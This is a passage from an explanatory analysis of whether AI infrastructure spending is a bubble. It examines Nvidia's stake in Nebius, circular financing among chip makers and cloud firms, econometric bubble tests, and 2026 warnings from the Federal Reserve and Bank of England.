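A share that will earn $10 next year, with earnings growing 5% a year after that, is worth $250 to investors who require a 9% return. If they require 12%, it is worth about $143, although nothing about the business has changed.

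Overbuilding is easier to check, at least for now. In the earlier example of a megawatt with chips that last five years, new capacity pays for itself until rent falls from $25 million a year to about $15 million. Nebius's rents were still rising in November. But much of the capacity under construction will open in 2027 and 2028, and today's rents are a poor guide to what tenants will pay then.

### How economists test for a bubble

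Wang and Chen start from a simple equation:

price = fundamental value + bubble component

The fundamental value is what the expected cash flows are worth today. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $80 but sells for $100, so its bubble component is $20. Investors who want a 10% return will pay the extra $20 only if they expect it to grow to $22 in a year. If they also see a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts and wipes out the $20, they need it to reach $27.50 if it survives:

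(0.8 × $27.50 + 0.2 × $0) ÷ 1.10 = $20

In this example, a bubble that might burst has to grow by 37.5% a year to keep investors interested. Economists therefore look for prices that accelerate. Two related tests, SADF and GSADF, check whether a price is growing explosively, so that each rise tends to lead to a bigger one. They repeat the calculation over many stretches of the price history so that a long calm period doesn't hide a late surge. Another method, LPPL, checks for growth that speeds up while the price swings at shorter and shorter intervals. A newer version adds a measure of hype based on text.

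These tests can find a suspicious pattern, but they can't prove that a price is unjustified, because a run of good news can also make share prices rise faster and faster. Wang and Chen, drawing on the economist Eugene Fama, describe a different weakness in comparing the price with fundamental value. If a share looks 50% too expensive, investors may be wrong, or the forecast used to estimate its value may be too gloomy.

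Wang and Chen respond by proposing a combination of methods: mapping how much each company depends on AI, estimating its fundamental value, testing its price movements, measuring hype and sales of new securities, and checking whether its capital expenditure pays back. They apply these separately to each layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to AI models and applications.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see bubble-like features in highly valued private AI labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. The largest listed infrastructure companies have much more support from revenue and high margins. Wang and Chen call their empirical design illustrative, so their conclusion is better read as a judgment on existing evidence than as a test result. They wrote in May 2026,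 before the October sell-off.

Circular financing makes it harder to judge the layers separately. Nvidia's revenue is among the best evidence that the chip layer is sound, but some of it comes from labs and neoclouds that Nvidia has funded. If those customers are overvalued and can't keep raising money, Nvidia's fundamental value is lower than its sales suggest. The Nebius investment is too small to affect this calculation much, and the AI labs that Nvidia supports matter far more.

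### What the Federal Reserve reported

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Reserve published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report. According to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (2026), the report included a section on borrowing to build data centres, which none of the previous five editions had.

The Fed described circular financing as a combination of guarantees and shareholdings. GPU makers often help smaller companies buy chips by guaranteeing the resale value of the chips those companies pledge for loans. Chip makers and hyperscalers also often own shares in the companies they support this way, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's report for Yicai. The Nebius deal has only half of this structure, since Nvidia owns a stake but has given Nebius no known guarantee.

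Fed staff were concerned that strong companies might have to absorb the losses of weak ones. They counted more than $1 trillion in leases that had been signed but had not yet begun at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The same companies had more than $2 trillion in other commitments, mainly residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. Their debt, by comparison, was on course to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

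The Fed warned that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because it added up future payments without discounting them. A company that owes $1 billion a year for 20 years has $20 billion of commitments by this method, but at an interest rate of 6% those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. Some commitments, such as the guarantees, may also never require payment.

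Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees and similar support for other companies | $0.115 trillion |

By this estimate, which is not the Fed's own, support for other companies makes up about 4% of the total. Including Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, which came after the filings, raises that share to about 7%. The $3 trillion therefore consists mostly of companies' promises to pay for their own buildings, power and equipment, which makes it a much better measure of the industry's commitment to growth than of circular financing.

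The $3 trillion total doesn't include Nvidia's investment in Nebius, because Nvidia has already paid and has no further commitment under the warrant. It could include some of what Meta owes Nebius, since Meta is one of the seven companies and has promised to pay for capacity that opens in 2027. In that case, the Nebius-related part would be a customer's promise to pay rent, which is what critics of circular financing want to see.

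The Fed also found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This was about 31% of the debt investment-grade non-financial companies had issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in the financing. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders held much of the riskier debt. Even so, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

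The evidence from share prices was mixed. Prices were high compared with earnings by historical standards, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. But the ratio of prices to expected earnings had reportedly fallen over the past year because analysts had raised their earnings forecasts faster than share prices rose.

In a widely reported survey by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. That was 20 of the 23 people surveyed at banks, investment funds and advisory firms, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. The change is too large to dismiss, but the answers covered several dangers. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) listed cyberattacks, a slowdown in AI earnings and complex financing. The 20 could therefore include someone who feared AI-assisted hacking but thought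 AI shares were cheap.

### Governor Barr's speech

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed circular financing more directly in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November. He warned that opaque arrangements can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which companies will take the losses may sell their holdings in all of them.

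Barr estimated that large cloud companies and GPU makers have bought shares worth more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The recipients use that money to buy or rent chips and computing from the same investors. The stakes are small compared with the investors' balance sheets, but the start-ups depend on them. Barr said the start-ups will eventually need to replace their investors' money with revenue from paying customers.

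Nebius meets that standard better than most start-ups would, because its customers have prepaid far more than Nvidia invested. Barr didn't apply the standard to Nebius, and the Fed's report is about the whole industry rather than this deal in particular.

Despite the $3 trillion headline, Barr was not very worried about direct losses, because debt still paid for a limited part of the boom and the largest banks had plenty of capital. By the Fed's comparison, the large cloud companies had not yet invested or borrowed as much in total as telecom companies did in the cycle that began in 1995. Barr saw more danger in hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to buy shares and might have to sell quickly.

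### The Bank of England and the IMF

The Bank of England had been worried about share prices for longer. In its December *Financial Stability Report* (2025), it judged American valuations to be "close to the most stretched they have been since the dot-com bubble". In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it found that some measures had become more stretched, although rising earnings explained part of the increase in prices. It also warned that AI companies were using increasingly complex and opaque debt, but it had found little evidence so far that this borrowing made it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money.

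By the next edition, on 26 November, AI shares had fallen sharply, but the Bank still thought valuations were high. It also described the financing of data centres as increasingly circular, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. The Bank concluded that financing on this scale was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

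The International Monetary Fund has also flagged circular financing among AI companies, according to Shaping Tomorrow's May 2026 survey of financing risks, *Off the Books*.

Central banks have to prepare for unlikely but very damaging outcomes, so these warnings are not official forecasts of a crash. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, for example, warned that AI investment would threaten financial stability if markets had overvalued the returns or if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

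### The case that circular deals are a warning sign

Critics have good reason to ask why a company needs its supplier's money. Nvidia also profits from the chip sales that follow, so it can accept a worse investment than an investor that doesn't sell chips could.

Suppose a neocloud offers a stake for $1 billion, and independent investors turn it down because they think it is worth only $800 million. If buying the stake would lead to $600 million of extra chip sales, Nvidia would earn about $450 million on them at its gross margin of about 75%. After subtracting the $200 million it overpaid for the stake, it would still be about $250 million ahead. Many such deals could pay for data centres that no independent investor would fund. Other companies might then see the orders, conclude that demand was booming, and build more themselves.

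The Nebius deal doesn't fit this example well, because independent investors were already paying slightly more for the shares than Nvidia did. Other investors, lenders and customers also provided most of the money Nebius raised in 2026. Nebius had no trouble selling notes in September 2025, when Nvidia's stake was tiny, which weakens the objection that the others came because Nvidia did.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that Nebius depends on new funding. Without it, Nebius would have to cut its 2027 building plans severely, even with all its current capacity sold. Its contracts with Nvidia-funded AI labs are also partly circular, though they are a small part of its backlog.

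### The case that they are ordinary investments during a shortage

Suppliers can also have sound reasons to invest in customers. Nvidia sees orders from across the industry, so it may be better than a bank at judging a cloud company with a short credit history. It also gains a customer that isn't designing its own chips.

Much of what is known about Nebius supports this view. Its rising rents and large prepayments are signs of more demand than it can serve, and they would look the same without Nvidia's investment.

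But a shortage is a better explanation for why the investment looked safe than for why Nvidia made it. If every chip already has a buyer, Nvidia doesn't need to fund customers to create demand. It may have invested for the ordinary reason that it expected the shares to rise. It may also have wanted more customers for 2027 and 2028, when chips could be easier to get and the hyperscalers may rely more on their own designs.

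That second motive is sensible for Nvidia, but it is also what critics fear. A supplier that prepares for weaker demand by funding new buyers may help the industry build too much. So the investment could turn out well for Nvidia and still add to a glut, particularly if other suppliers do the same.

### What one deal can't show about a market

The deal is weak evidence of a bubble mainly because it could easily have happened without one. A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is in a bubble. She expects to see suppliers investing in customers in 90% of bubbles, but also in 70% of genuine shortages. After learning of such an investment, she should raise her estimate to:

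(0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 46%

Suppose instead she learns that rents have collapsed, which she expects in 60% of bubbles and only 10% of shortages. The same formula gives an 80% chance of a bubble. This raises her estimate much more because rents collapse far less often when demand is real.

Nebius is also unusual among neoclouds because it has listed shares, published accounts and large contracts with two of the richest companies in the world. A private neocloud with borrowed chips and no such contracts could be in serious trouble while Nebius was doing well. Nebius could also fail because of construction delays even if the market was short of computing capacity.

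A $2 billion stake also cannot show whether many similar investments would fail together. Suppose suppliers own 50 stakes of $2 billion each, about the $100 billion that Barr described, and each has a 10% chance of becoming worthless. If the failures have unrelated causes, the suppliers would lose about $10 billion on average, with about a 1% chance of losing more than $20 billion. If every neocloud depends on the same demand for AI, the suppliers could instead have a 10% chance of losing the whole $100 billion. An investor who examined only the Nebius stake would find the same 10% risk in both cases.
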